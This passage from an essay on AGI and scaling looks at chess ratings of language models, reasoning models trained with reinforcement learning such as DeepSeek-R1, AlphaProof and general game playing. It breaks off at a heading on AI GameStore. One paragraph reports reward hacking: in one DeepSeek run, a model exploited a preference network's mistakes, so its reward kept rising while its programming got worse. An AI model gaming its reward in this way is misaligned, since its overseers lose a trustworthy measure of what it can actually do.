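Bakshi goes further and argues that scaling alone cannot produce AGI, because his requirements belong to different levels of description and can't be reduced to one another. This doesn't follow, because one learning process might satisfy several requirements that need separate explanations. Economists, for example, can't restate their laws in the language of physics, even though economies are entirely physical. Still, Bakshi offers five predictions that could prove him wrong, which makes his thesis easier to test than most claims about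 missing ingredients.

Patel's sceptic complained more concretely in 2023 that many MMLU questions tested only memory, while GPT-4 completed just 1.7% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test of real programming work. That evidence is now badly out of date. The AI achievements from 2026 that Genewein and colleagues list include translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks.

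### Scaling in 2026

Single benchmarks become useless for tracking progress once models get nearly everything right. Epoch AI, a research institute, therefore combines many of them into its Capabilities Index, which puts old and new models on one scale. Its pages *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) give scores of 125.8 for GPT-4 (March 2023), 150 for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 167 for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026). Epoch found that the best score had risen faster since April 2024 than it had before, so the index shows no plateau.

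It doesn't show that scale caused the rise, however. Genewein and colleagues estimate tenfold yearly growth in effective compute, to which better hardware contributes a factor of about 1.5, higher spending 2.5 and more efficient algorithms 3. Measured in orders of magnitude, better algorithms account for nearly half of the growth, and they required research as well as money.

Training has also moved beyond predicting more text. In 2020 Brown and colleagues warned that scaling pure prediction would probably run into limits, and suggested adding reinforcement learning, images and objectives learned from people. Developers have since added all three. They also connect models to tools and let them work through a problem at length before answering.

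Some benefits that Gwern expected from scale have yet to arrive. In 2022 he predicted that the largest vision models would come to resist adversarial examples, inputs designed to fool them, without special research. He also expected continual learning, in which a model keeps learning while in use, to follow naturally from ongoing training. In notes added later to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, he called the prediction about adversarial examples unproven and wrote that developers were not yet using continual learning.

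The steady rise in the index since 2020 refutes the claim that large neural networks were about to stop improving. It supports the strong scaling hypothesis less clearly, because the models at the top of the index learn from rewards as well as text. GPT-6 Astra is more than a scaled-up GPT-3 under the rule that a change in what a system learns from counts as a new method.

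## Language models that play chess

Unlike Deep Blue, which was built for chess, large language models picked up the game while learning to predict text, because the internet contains millions of recorded games.

### From move lists to a board

A typical game record begins "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6". A language model processes this like any other text, so it learns to predict the next move as it would the next word. To play the model, a user types in the moves so far and takes its continuation as its reply. Nobody gives the model a search program or an evaluation function.

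Memorized openings only help a model early in most games, which soon reach a position that nobody has recorded. The move notation also omits much of the position, since "Nf3" records that a knight moved to f3 but not where it came from or which other pieces are still on the board. To predict later moves well, a model needs some internal equivalent of a board.

Researchers look for a representation of the board inside a network using probes, which are small classifiers trained to read properties such as what stands on a given square from the network's internal numbers. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or any indication that there was a board. Their probe misclassified 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% when they applied the same method to an untrained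 network. They then altered the internal numbers to represent a slightly different position, and the model's predictions shifted to moves that were legal there. This shift is evidence that the network uses the board information, which the probe alone could not show.

Karvonen found the same in chess, in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024). His network had also learned to estimate the players' skill, which helps it predict moves because weak players choose different ones. When games began with 20 random moves, its win rate against the weakest version of Stockfish fell from about 70% to 17%. Raising its internal estimate of skill brought the win rate back up to about 43%. The network had therefore played badly partly because it was imitating the weak players it inferred from the random opening.

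Both these networks were trained on a single game. They show that a network can learn to track the board from move lists alone, but not that a general chatbot has learned to do so reliably.

### The first ratings

In September 2023, users noticed that OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played respectable chess. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher estimated its rating at about 1750, the level of a decent club player, though it made an illegal move in 16% of games. OpenAI's chat models, including GPT-4, were less reliable.

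This skill came partly from people's choices about training data. OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) mentions that GPT-4's training text included chess games, and only those of players rated 1800 or higher. Selecting game records still takes far less work than writing Deep Blue's 8,000 features into a chip.

Most later models were worse. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 50 of them against an opponent that moved at random. Only reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, scored above 50%. The others lost 72% of their games on average by failing to give a valid response, even though they could ask for a list of legal moves. Against a chess engine, OpenAI's o3 reached a rating of 758 at its low reasoning setting.

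### Kaggle Game Arena

In August 2025, Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, launched Game Arena, where language models play games against each other. Eight models entered the first chess knockout, which o3 won, Chessdom reported. The Spectator's chess column called the play "woeful", but noted that most games ended in checkmate rather than disqualification for illegal moves. The openings usually made sense and the serious errors came later, as we would expect if the models had memorized the openings.

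The knockout was mainly an exhibition. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a fuller ranking, in which each pair of models plays 40 games. A model sees the position and the moves so far, but no list of legal moves, and it loses if it attempts four illegal moves in a row. As of February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro led with a rating of 1325, ahead of GPT-5.2 with 933 and Claude Opus 4.5 with 236. These ratings can't be compared with human ones because the scale sets the weakest model at zero. The gap between the top two implies that Gemini would score about 90% against GPT-5.2.

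In poker, GPT-5.2 won the most over 180,000 hands, while Gemini 3 Pro, the best chess player among these models, lost money overall. If chess measured a general talent for strategy, Gemini 3 Pro should at least have broken even.

### Ratings in 2026

Two later sets of ratings are tied to Lichess, a free chess site whose ratings run somewhat higher than official ones. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) rates Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2201 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 2071 after 32 games each. On chessbenchllm's public leaderboard, *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, Gemini 4 Carbon led by mid-November 2026 with 2243, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 2178, while GPT-6 Astra had 1996. Carbon had played only 13 games, so its lead may not last.

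The two sources' ratings agree for Gemini 3.1 Pro but differ by almost 500 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, which the leaderboard rates at 1587 with the same reasoning setting. The sources use different opponents and small samples, and a gap this large suggests that a model's rating depends partly on the harness. chessbenchllm warns that models would probably do worse against people, who are better at finding and exploiting systematic weaknesses.

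The leaderboard tests many models with different amounts of reasoning, which shows what extra compute buys during play.

| Model | Rating with little or no reasoning | Rating with more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 328 | 1866 |
| GPT-5 | 201 | 1085 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 175 | 1010 |
| GPT-5.2 | 645 | 1072 |
| GPT-5.5 | 103 | 378 |

For Gemini 3 Flash, the stronger setting cost about 78 times as much per game, which is roughly 240 points gained per doubling of cost. Chess engines gain 60 to 99 points per doubling of compute. Cost is only a rough guide to compute, and points are easier to gain from a very low start. Still, most of the language models in the table don't play passably without reasoning. This makes it hard to accept the account Kelly (2026) gives on Google's behalf in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, that language models play by pattern recognition and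 "intuition", much as people do. Models that played this way should be passable without reasoning.

Language models attempt illegal moves less often than they used to, but they still do it. On the same leaderboard, 99.5% of GPT-6 Astra's first attempts at its high setting were legal, compared with 97.2% of GPT-5.5's. If errors are independent, Astra has about an 18% chance of attempting at least one illegal move in a 40-move game, and GPT-5.5 has about a 68% chance. Competent human players hardly ever attempt an illegal move.

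Unfamiliar positions are much harder for language models. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) compared positions that are common in training data with positions unlike anything in it. In the unfamiliar positions, every GPT model tested gave an illegal move at least 70% of the time. GPT-5 was tested at its lowest reasoning setting, so its result doesn't show what it can do with more reasoning. Still, a model that often makes illegal moves in unfamiliar positions has not fully learned the rules.

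### Grandmaster strength from a narrow transformer

DeepMind used the same type of network to build a model that only plays chess. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues took the positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, which gave about 15 billion examples. They trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict these estimates. To choose a move, the model scores every legal move in the current position and picks the best, without looking further ahead. It reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against people, but only 2299 against other programs.

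"Without search" describes only how the network plays. Stockfish used search to label the examples, and the network learned to approximate the results. Stockfish also helped finish won games, because the network could play without making progress when several moves looked certain to win.

An earlier experiment shows how much the labels mattered. p.b. (2022), in *Research agenda*, trained a transformer to predict human moves and found that making it bigger eventually stopped helping. It would play a string of sensible moves and then leave a rook where the opponent could simply take it. p.b. wondered whether deep learning lacked the ability to think a problem through, but allowed that this ability might emerge at a larger scale. DeepMind's transformer did not have to learn to calculate, because its training data already contained the results of Stockfish's calculations.

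The DeepMind network accepts only chess positions, so it cannot process a written question about chess. GPT-3 is also a transformer, but its breadth came mainly from its training data, so we can't predict how general a system will be from its architecture alone.

Bhaskar and colleagues built Queen, which connects a small general language model to a chess network so that it can explain its moves in words. They first taught the language model to read the chess network's internal numbers by asking it questions about the board. Then, in seven rounds of training, the model analysed the positions after its candidate moves, combined the results into a better explanation, and learned to produce that explanation directly. Stockfish filtered out the mistakes. Queen's rating rose from 1782 to 2697, above every general model they tested and close to the median grandmaster's 2730.

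Bhaskar and colleagues used two controls to show where the model's strength came from. When they replaced the chess network with a written list of the pieces, the rating after the first stage was 514 instead of 1782. Skipping the questions about the board had the same effect. The language model needed both the chess network's knowledge and a way to read it. The researchers did not report whether learning chess made the model better at anything else.

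### Does playing games improve reasoning elsewhere?

SPIRAL (Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of that question. The team trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, by having it play Kuhn poker, which uses a three-card deck, against itself. Like AlphaZero, the model learned from wins and losses, but it wrote out its reasoning before each move. The training contained no mathematics problems, yet the model's scores rose by 8.6% on mathematics tests and 8.4% on general reasoning tests. The model improved less when it imitated 25,000 games played by a stronger model or when it played against fixed opponents. The researchers attribute the transfer to habits useful in both poker and mathematics, such as working through cases and calculating expected values.

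Unlike AlphaZero's networks, a language model writes out its reasoning in text whatever the task, so a habit it learns on one task can at least show up on another.

The size of the effect is less certain, because Qwen models sometimes improve for reasons that have little to do with the training task. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained a Qwen mathematics model with random rewards, and its score on a standard mathematics test still rose by about 21 points. Models from other families gained little or nothing. A later version of the SPIRAL paper also reports gains on Llama models, which makes it less likely that a quirk of Qwen explains the whole effect. A control group trained on poker with random rewards would be a stronger test.

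Results in chess have so far been less encouraging. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025), Hwang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen and Llama models on chess puzzles. In one version of the training, models were rewarded only for finding the best move. In another, they got partial credit based on a chess network that rated every move. Partial credit worked better, but all the models levelled off far below expert strength. The researchers concluded that the models had too little knowledge of chess to begin with, and that reinforcement learning could not make up for it.

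We shouldn't expect learning chess to make language models much better at other things, since it doesn't clearly do so for people. In a trial in England with about 4,000 pupils in 100 schools, a year of chess lessons had no measurable effect on mathematics results a year later.

### Zork and newly generated games

People have written a great deal about chess and poker, so less familiar tasks should tell us more about generality. Two studies from 2026 offer conflicting evidence.

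In *Playing With AI*, Gerrits (2026) tested chatbots on *Zork*, a 1977 text adventure in which the player explores an underground empire by typing commands. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with about 75 of 350 points, and the average score was under 10%. Neither a detailed manual nor extended thinking helped. ChatGPT kept going back to open a mailbox it had already emptied. Gerrits suggests that the limitation is probably "qualitative", meaning that larger models and more data would not remove it.

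The failures are real, but they don't support that conclusion. Gerrits ran each setting five times and tested no human players, so nobody knows what a beginner would score in this famously difficult game. He also didn't compare models of increasing size, which a claim about scaling requires. At least one of his examples of poor reasoning looks like good play. Claude proposed dropping objects to mark its path through a maze. Gerrits thinks a person would probably not do this, but the maze's rooms have identical descriptions, and dropping objects is the classic way to tell them apart.

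*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that invents card games with betting. In one game, each player gets three cards from a deck of eight and may peek at an opponent's card at the risk of paying a chip. A pair of jacks adds extra points, and every king subtracts three. Twelve language models received the rulebook and a list of legal actions, and played more than 40,000 matches across 50 such games.

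The researchers could calculate perfect play for 27 of the 50 games. The best models broke even against it, and 99.1% of GPT-6 Astra's decisions were as good as any alternative. The models' ranking on the 50 games also closely predicted their ranking on six new ones, including a board game, a market and a negotiation. Nobody had trained the models on these particular games, and people supplied only the rules.

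This is much better evidence of generality than a chess rating, but it has limits. The models chose their actions from a menu, so they couldn't make the illegal moves that spoil so many chess games. Each match was a single deal, so they never had to learn from experience. Most of the hardest games were too large to solve. Like XLand's tasks, the invented games also recombine a limited set of parts, most of them familiar from poker.

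### What a chess rating leaves out

In these results, chess strength and generality are only loosely connected. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro performed almost equally on the invented betting games, but Gemini is more than 1,000 points higher on the chess leaderboard, a gap at which it should score over 99% against GPT-5.4. The leaderboard also rates gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, from 2023, at 1643, far above GPT-5.5 at any setting, though hardly anyone would choose the older model for any other work. Queen and DeepMind's transformer, which can only play chess, outplay all of these models.

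A chess rating is therefore a poor measure of the distance to general intelligence, but that distance could still be one of kind or of degree. Someone who thinks it is one of degree can point out that general models have improved a great deal at a game they were not built for. On the same leaderboard, OpenAI's o1 from December 2024 is rated 148, o3 from April 2025 is rated 1334, and GPT-6 Astra is rated 1996. A sceptic can answer that the developers may simply have added more chess to the training, which outsiders can't check. The rise is evidence of growing generality only if it came from training on other things.

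## Reasoning models and reinforcement learning on language

Gemini 3 Flash gained about 1,500 points on the chess leaderboard when it reasoned at length before each move. Language models learn to reason like this largely through reinforcement learning, the method used to master board games. Developers take a model already trained on much of the internet and have it practise on problems whose answers a program can check. In this process, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model is rewarded for correct answers as a game-playing system is rewarded for wins.

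OpenAI released the first well-known reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 but published little about its training. The Chinese company DeepSeek then described its own method in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

### How the training works

DeepSeek's procedure has four steps:

1. The model reads a question and writes several solutions. It picks each token partly at random, so the solutions differ.
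2. A program gives each solution a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. In mathematics, the program compares the final answer with the known one. In programming, it runs the code on test cases.
3. The program calculates each solution's advantage, which measures how far its reward lies above or below the group average.
4. Training adjusts the model's weights so that the tokens in above-average solutions become more probable and those in below-average solutions less probable.

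For a group of $G$ solutions with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of solution $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary.

Suppose the question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5, and the model writes four solutions.

| Solution | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
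|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, then subtracts the 6 numbers it counted twice | 47 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Forgets to subtract | 53 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Forgets to subtract | 53 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Subtracts 5 instead of 6 | 48 | 0 | −0.58 |

The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the correct solution's advantage is 0.75/0.433, or 1.73. If a simplified model had only one right and one wrong method and used the right one 25% of the time, this update with a step size of 0.5 would raise that to about 29%. The real training also limits how much a single update can change the probabilities.

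The program checks only the final answer, so every token in a solution gets the same advantage. A faulty argument that happens to reach 47 would receive the same reward as a sound one.

If all four solutions are wrong, the average reward is zero and so is every advantage. Cai, Fang and colleagues point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) that the model then learns nothing from the question's rewards. This is most likely to happen on the hardest problems, from which the model has the most to learn.

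### How it compares with AlphaZero

DeepSeek trained its first reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning and showed it no worked solutions during this stage. The model's name recalls AlphaZero, and most parts of the two training procedures correspond.

| | AlphaZero | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random weights | A language model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens |
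| One action | A move | A token |
| One attempt | A game | A written solution |
| Reward | Result under the rules | Correct answer or passed tests |
| How it improves | Imitates the moves its search preferred | Makes above-average solutions more probable |
| Source of practice | Games against itself | A fixed collection of questions |
| Use of extra compute after training | Searches more positions | Writes longer solutions |
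| Networks | One per game | One for all subjects |

The biggest difference from AlphaZero is the lack of a tree search. DeepSeek's researchers tried Monte Carlo tree search but could not get the model to keep improving with it. A chess position has a few dozen legal moves, while a language model chooses among many thousands of tokens at every step. The researchers limited how many continuations the search could explore, but then it could get stuck on mediocre ones. They also had trouble training a network to judge half-finished solutions, and AlphaZero's search depends on a similar network to judge positions.

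Longer reasoning lets a language model do some of what AlphaZero does through search. The model can try an approach, detect a mistake and start again, all within one piece of text. AlphaZero's designers programmed a rule for choosing which line to explore next, but nobody programs such a rule into a reasoning model.

Self-play also gave AlphaZero an opponent that, unlike a list of questions, improved at the same rate as it did, so its practice was never much too easy or too hard.

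### What DeepSeek-R1-Zero gained

DeepSeek trained the model for 10,400 steps, sampling 16 solutions to each of 32 questions per step, or about 5.3 million solutions in total. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a US mathematics contest for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%. Both scores after training are far above the average human contestant's.

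Some of AIME's problems may have been in the base model's training text, although DeepSeek filtered out close matches. The 2024 Chinese high-school olympiad is a better test because it took place after that text was collected. DeepSeek-R1-Zero scored 88.1% on it, compared with 43.2% for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model built on the same base.

The model's solutions also grew longer during training, although it was not rewarded for length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. DeepSeek's researchers say the model developed reflection by itself. That may be too generous, since they also say the base model had seen a lot of mathematical reasoning on the web, including answers written by OpenAI's models.

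People supplied far less for each subject than Deep Blue's team did for chess. The main inputs were about 26,000 mathematics questions, 22,000 science questions, 15,000 logic puzzles and a similar number of programming tasks, each with a way to check the answer.

The gains did not extend to every task. On AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges responses to general requests, DeepSeek-R1-Zero scored 24.7%, compared with 70% for DeepSeek-V3. The final model, DeepSeek-R1, reached 87.6%, but only after DeepSeek added examples of good writing and rewards from a network trained to predict which response a judge would prefer.

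The method's success also depended on the starting model. DeepSeek's early attempts with base models of 7 billion and 16 billion weights brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, while much larger models improved substantially. Size was not the only factor, since a 7-billion-weight model specialised in mathematics later reached 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for a version not trained with this method.

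### AlphaProof

AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, is closer to AlphaZero because it kept the tree search. It writes proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. Lean rejects invalid steps and shows what remains to be proved after each valid one, much as the rules of chess determine the position after each move. That makes tree search practical, which it wasn't for DeepSeek's ordinary text.

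Few problems existed in Lean, so Google DeepMind had a language model translate about a million from ordinary language. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), the system trained on 80 million formal problems in all. For a hard new problem, it could also generate many variants and train on those before trying again.

In 2024 AlphaProof reached silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, with help from a second system for geometry. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants get four and a half hours for three problems. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Aristotle, which uses tree search as AlphaProof does, reached gold-medal level in 2025, and that another system solved all 12 problems in that year's Putnam competition for university students.

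Like AlphaZero, AlphaProof was still a specialist and could not write a letter. But in July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad from language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary English.

### The case for a difference of degree

AlphaZero used a general method, but each player it produced could play only one game. The same basic idea, applied to a broad language model, produced a single network that is good at contest mathematics, programming and science questions, without anyone having to design a component for each subject. If combining two existing methods can extend a system's abilities this much, perhaps general intelligence requires only further progress of the same kind.

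Computer use fits this account. DeepSeek-R1 could not use a search engine or a calculator, but its developers expected that to be easy to fix, because a program can check whether a model has completed a task on a computer. Models have since become much better at such work. Genewein and colleagues list a 2026 result in which AI autonomously found nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux and drafted repairs.

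METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. The figure had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, and about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. METR later found an error that had inflated recent values by up to a fifth, and other estimates of the recent doubling time are nearer four months.

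A model with a horizon of 214 minutes fails half of the tasks of that length, a failure rate few employers would accept. METR's tasks are mostly in software and easy to score, so they resemble what the models trained on. METR has also run out of sufficiently long tasks. In May 2026 it estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more, but it considers measurements beyond 16 hours unreliable.

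In research mathematics, Genewein and colleagues' list includes a proof about when solutions to a version of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow break down and a proposed Lean proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the advantage of quantum computers. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers* (October 2026) that many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs and that OpenAI warned of possible errors in the rest.

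Lean can check that a proof is valid, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the statement in Lean expresses the intended claim. A list of successes also doesn't show how many problems a model failed to solve or how much help it had. Even so, new proofs are hard to dismiss as text repeated from the training data.

Neither kind of evidence isolates reinforcement learning. Over the same years developers also built larger models, improved their data and wrote better harnesses.

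### Where no program can check the answer

Reinforcement learning needs a reliable reward, and much of what people do doesn't provide one. A program can check a sum, but it can't check whether an essay is persuasive or a treaty is wise. DeepSeek even left mathematical proofs out of its training because they were too difficult to check.

Developers can train a second network to predict what people would prefer and use its score as the reward, but the model may then learn to exploit the second network's mistakes. DeepSeek saw this in one run, where the preference network's score kept rising while the model got worse at programming contests. DeepSeek therefore used such rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in DeepSeek-R1's final stage of training.

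One reply is that the set of checkable tasks can grow. AlphaProof added proofs to it by writing them in Lean, and language models can now check short answers in many subjects against a reference. Each new checker works for thousands of problems, so building one is a much better use of human work than writing an evaluation function for one game.

Another reply is that skills learned on checkable tasks may transfer to tasks that can't be checked. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) cites several studies that found transfer to unfamiliar domains. But most research of this kind both trains and tests models on tasks with verifiable answers, as *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) observes. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's poor score on general requests suggests that skills don't automatically transfer to open-ended work. This objection to the degree view seems the most serious of those discussed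 here, because adding compute doesn't determine what to reward.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

Some researchers doubt that reinforcement learning teaches models anything new. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models many attempts at each problem, before and after the training. They compared the models by pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts.

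An invented example with two problems shows why the number of attempts matters.

| | Chance of solving A per attempt | Chance of solving B per attempt | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 2% | 2% | 99% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far better on a single attempt, yet it has lost the ability to solve problem B.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in practice. The trained models solved more problems than the base models when given one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. The researchers also read the base model's solutions to 25 of the hardest school-level problems it had solved and found at least one with correct reasoning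 for 24 of them, so lucky guesses don't explain the result.

They concluded that the training "sharpens" the model, raising the probability of solutions it could already find. The way the training works makes this plausible. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, only about 1.6% of groups of 16 attempts will contain a correct solution to learn from, and if it never solves the problem, none will. The earlier finding that random rewards improved a Qwen model's mathematics also fits, since a random reward can't teach mathematics.

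However, whether a solution was "already there" depends on how many attempts we allow. AlphaZero's untrained network gave every legal move some probability, so it could have produced any brilliant game by chance, but nobody would say that it could play chess. Yue and colleagues accept that random typing would eventually produce any proof, but answer that their base models succeed within 128 to 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number. That is a fair answer, though a model that is right once in a thousand attempts isn't much use to someone who can't tell which attempt is right.

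Other researchers have moved the boundary by choosing the practice problems better:

- Cai and colleagues found the problems at the edge of a model's ability, showed it a few solutions written by a teacher, and then applied reinforcement learning. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary training lowered it by 0.5. Some of the gain may have come from the teacher.
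- *h1* (2025) describes training on school mathematics problems linked into gradually longer chains. The resulting model beat its starting model even at 128 attempts, on chains longer than any in its training. Training on the separate problems did not achieve this.
- *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that training in stages enabled a model to solve a whole family of synthetic puzzles.

All three gave the model problems of suitable difficulty, which AlphaZero got automatically from self-play. The limit that Yue and colleagues found may therefore come more from the choice of practice problems than from reinforcement learning itself.

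Other evidence suggests a firmer limit. *OMEGA* (2025) tested whether models could go beyond the mathematical skills they had practised. Reinforcement learning made them good at each separate skill, but it improved their ability to combine two skills much less reliably, and accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a different strategy. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) likewise describes it as unclear how far models can learn entirely new skills this way, rather than combine old ones.

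In October 2026, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) still described the question as debated. Its subtitle takes a position between the two camps, crediting the training with "a few decisions the base model would not make". The recent results in research mathematics are strong evidence that whole systems can find new strategies, but they come from much larger models than these experiments used, and nobody outside the companies knows how those models were trained.

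### Ord on the price of reinforcement learning

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in October 2025 that scaling up reinforcement learning yields surprisingly little per unit of compute. He relied on two charts that OpenAI published with o1. Letting the model reason for 100 times longer raised its AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, a rise from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more training compute. Results for o3, o1's successor, followed the same trend.

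He then combined this with other researchers' estimates of how much pretraining, the initial stage of learning to predict text, improves a model. Each model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used roughly 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before.

| Way to get one such step | Increase in that kind of compute |
|---|---|
| More pretraining | 100 times |
| Longer reasoning | 1,000 times |
| More reinforcement learning | 1,000,000 times |

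Ord calls this an educated guess, but there is good reason to expect a large difference. A model gets feedback on every token it predicts in pretraining, whereas in reinforcement learning it gets feedback only once per solution, and DeepSeek's solutions could be 65,536 tokens long.

The early gains were cheap only because developers had started with so little reinforcement learning. A tenfold increase raises the total training cost by about 9% when reinforcement learning costs 1% as much as pretraining, but 5.5-fold when the two cost the same. Ord thought the leading companies were close to that second point. Further progress would then depend on longer reasoning, which users pay for every time they use the model.

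Some of his evidence is weak. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 charts, and most of the analysis relies on scores in one contest. He also extrapolates from the training methods of 2024 and 2025, which researchers may make more efficient. But part of his forecast has held up. Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year, the stages after pretraining have started to use as much compute as pretraining, or more. Epoch AI's index was still rising at about its earlier rate in September 2026, but this compute-intensive phase has only just begun.

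If Ord is right, the gap could still be one of degree, but it might be too expensive to close. For a forecaster, that would be much the same as if a component were missing.

### Was this a new paradigm?

Under the rule for telling a new method from scaling, reasoning models are a new method. Their training data includes their own checked attempts as well as text, and their training objective includes reward as well as prediction, so only the transformer stays the same.

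Genewein and colleagues, by contrast, treat reinforcement learning after pretraining and longer reasoning during use as part of the current paradigm. They reserve "paradigm shift" for more dramatic changes, such as a completely new architecture or a model that learns by reinforcement from the start.

People who see a difference of degree can defend this broader definition. Pretraining and reinforcement learning were both familiar, and Brown and colleagues had suggested combining them in 2020, so nobody had to discover a new principle. The failures with small base models also suggest that reinforcement learning works only when pretraining has already given the model most of the abilities it needs.

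People who see a difference of kind can point to how little compute DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used. It took about 101,000 GPU hours, less than 4% of the roughly 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported for training DeepSeek-V3. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, 4% more compute for pretraining would have lowered the loss by about 0.2%. Reinforcement learning used no more compute than that and raised the AIME score fivefold. On this reading, pure prediction lacked something, and scaling it further would have been a very poor substitute for reinforcement learning.

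Each side's position on sharpening limits how it can use this argument. Sceptics who say that reinforcement learning only brings out what the base model could already do can't also claim that it supplies the component that prediction lacked. If believers in scaling say that reinforcement learning creates new abilities, they have to admit that prediction alone had not produced them.

The dispute over whether the gap is one of kind or of degree is likely to recur. Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that the current paradigm is insufficient for human-level AGI. They say it lacks abilities such as continual learning, a much larger working memory and robust decision-making in interactive environments. They expect researchers to add these as "evolutions" of today's methods, but someone who thinks the gap is one of kind could count each as a new component.

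## AI GameStore and ARC-AGI-3 as tests on unfamiliar games

Genewein and colleagues list robust decision-making in interactive environments among the missing abilities. Researchers test this ability with games that are new to the system. The results bear directly on the dispute because developers can't train a system on a game that nobody has written yet, although they can train it on similar ones.

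### General game playing

In general game playing, a program receives the rules of a game at run time and has to play it without earlier training on it. Researchers have held competitions for such programs since 2005. Deep Blue could not have entered one, because its designers built the rules of chess into the machine. AlphaZero's method can be applied to other games if it is given their rules, but it needs millions of practice games to play them well.

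Most general game-playing programs rely on Monte Carlo tree search. It needs no knowledge of strategy, since it can judge a position by playing many random games from there and averaging the results. Random play gives only a rough estimate, however, and researchers have designed many variants of the search, each better suited to some games than others.

In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had a language model design the search instead. They divided a game-playing program into a search mechanism and game knowledge. The search mechanism decides which move to examine next and how to use the results, and it has to work unchanged in every game. The game knowledge is a rough way of choosing moves and evaluating positions in one game. Gemini 3.5 Flash repeatedly edited the code of both parts, and the system kept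 the versions that played best across 50 training games. Because a good evaluation function can make a poor search look strong, the researchers compared each new search with AlphaZero's selection rule, giving both the same game knowledge.

The most consistent of the new searches modifies AlphaZero's. Among other changes, it multiplies the bonus for little-explored moves by 1 + 0.05 ln *A*, where *A* is the number of legal moves, and by another 1.25 if the game has hidden information. The first factor is about 1.18 for a chess position with 35 legal moves and 1.29 for an empty Go board with 361.

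With 50 milliseconds per move, the new searches ranked above AlphaZero's rule in about 62% of 19 games withheld from training and about 70% of 360 computer-generated games. They did much worse against programs built for a single game, scoring at most 41% in Othello, 10% in Go on a small board and 7% in chess, even against those programs' easiest settings. Li and colleagues conclude that better search helps a program use the knowledge it has, but can't make up for missing knowledge.

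In this work a language model wrote the evaluation functions, a job that had taken Deep Blue's team years. But people still had to supply exact rules that a computer could simulate. Someone starting an unfamiliar video game rarely has such rules, and learns most of the game's rules by playing.

### AI GameStore

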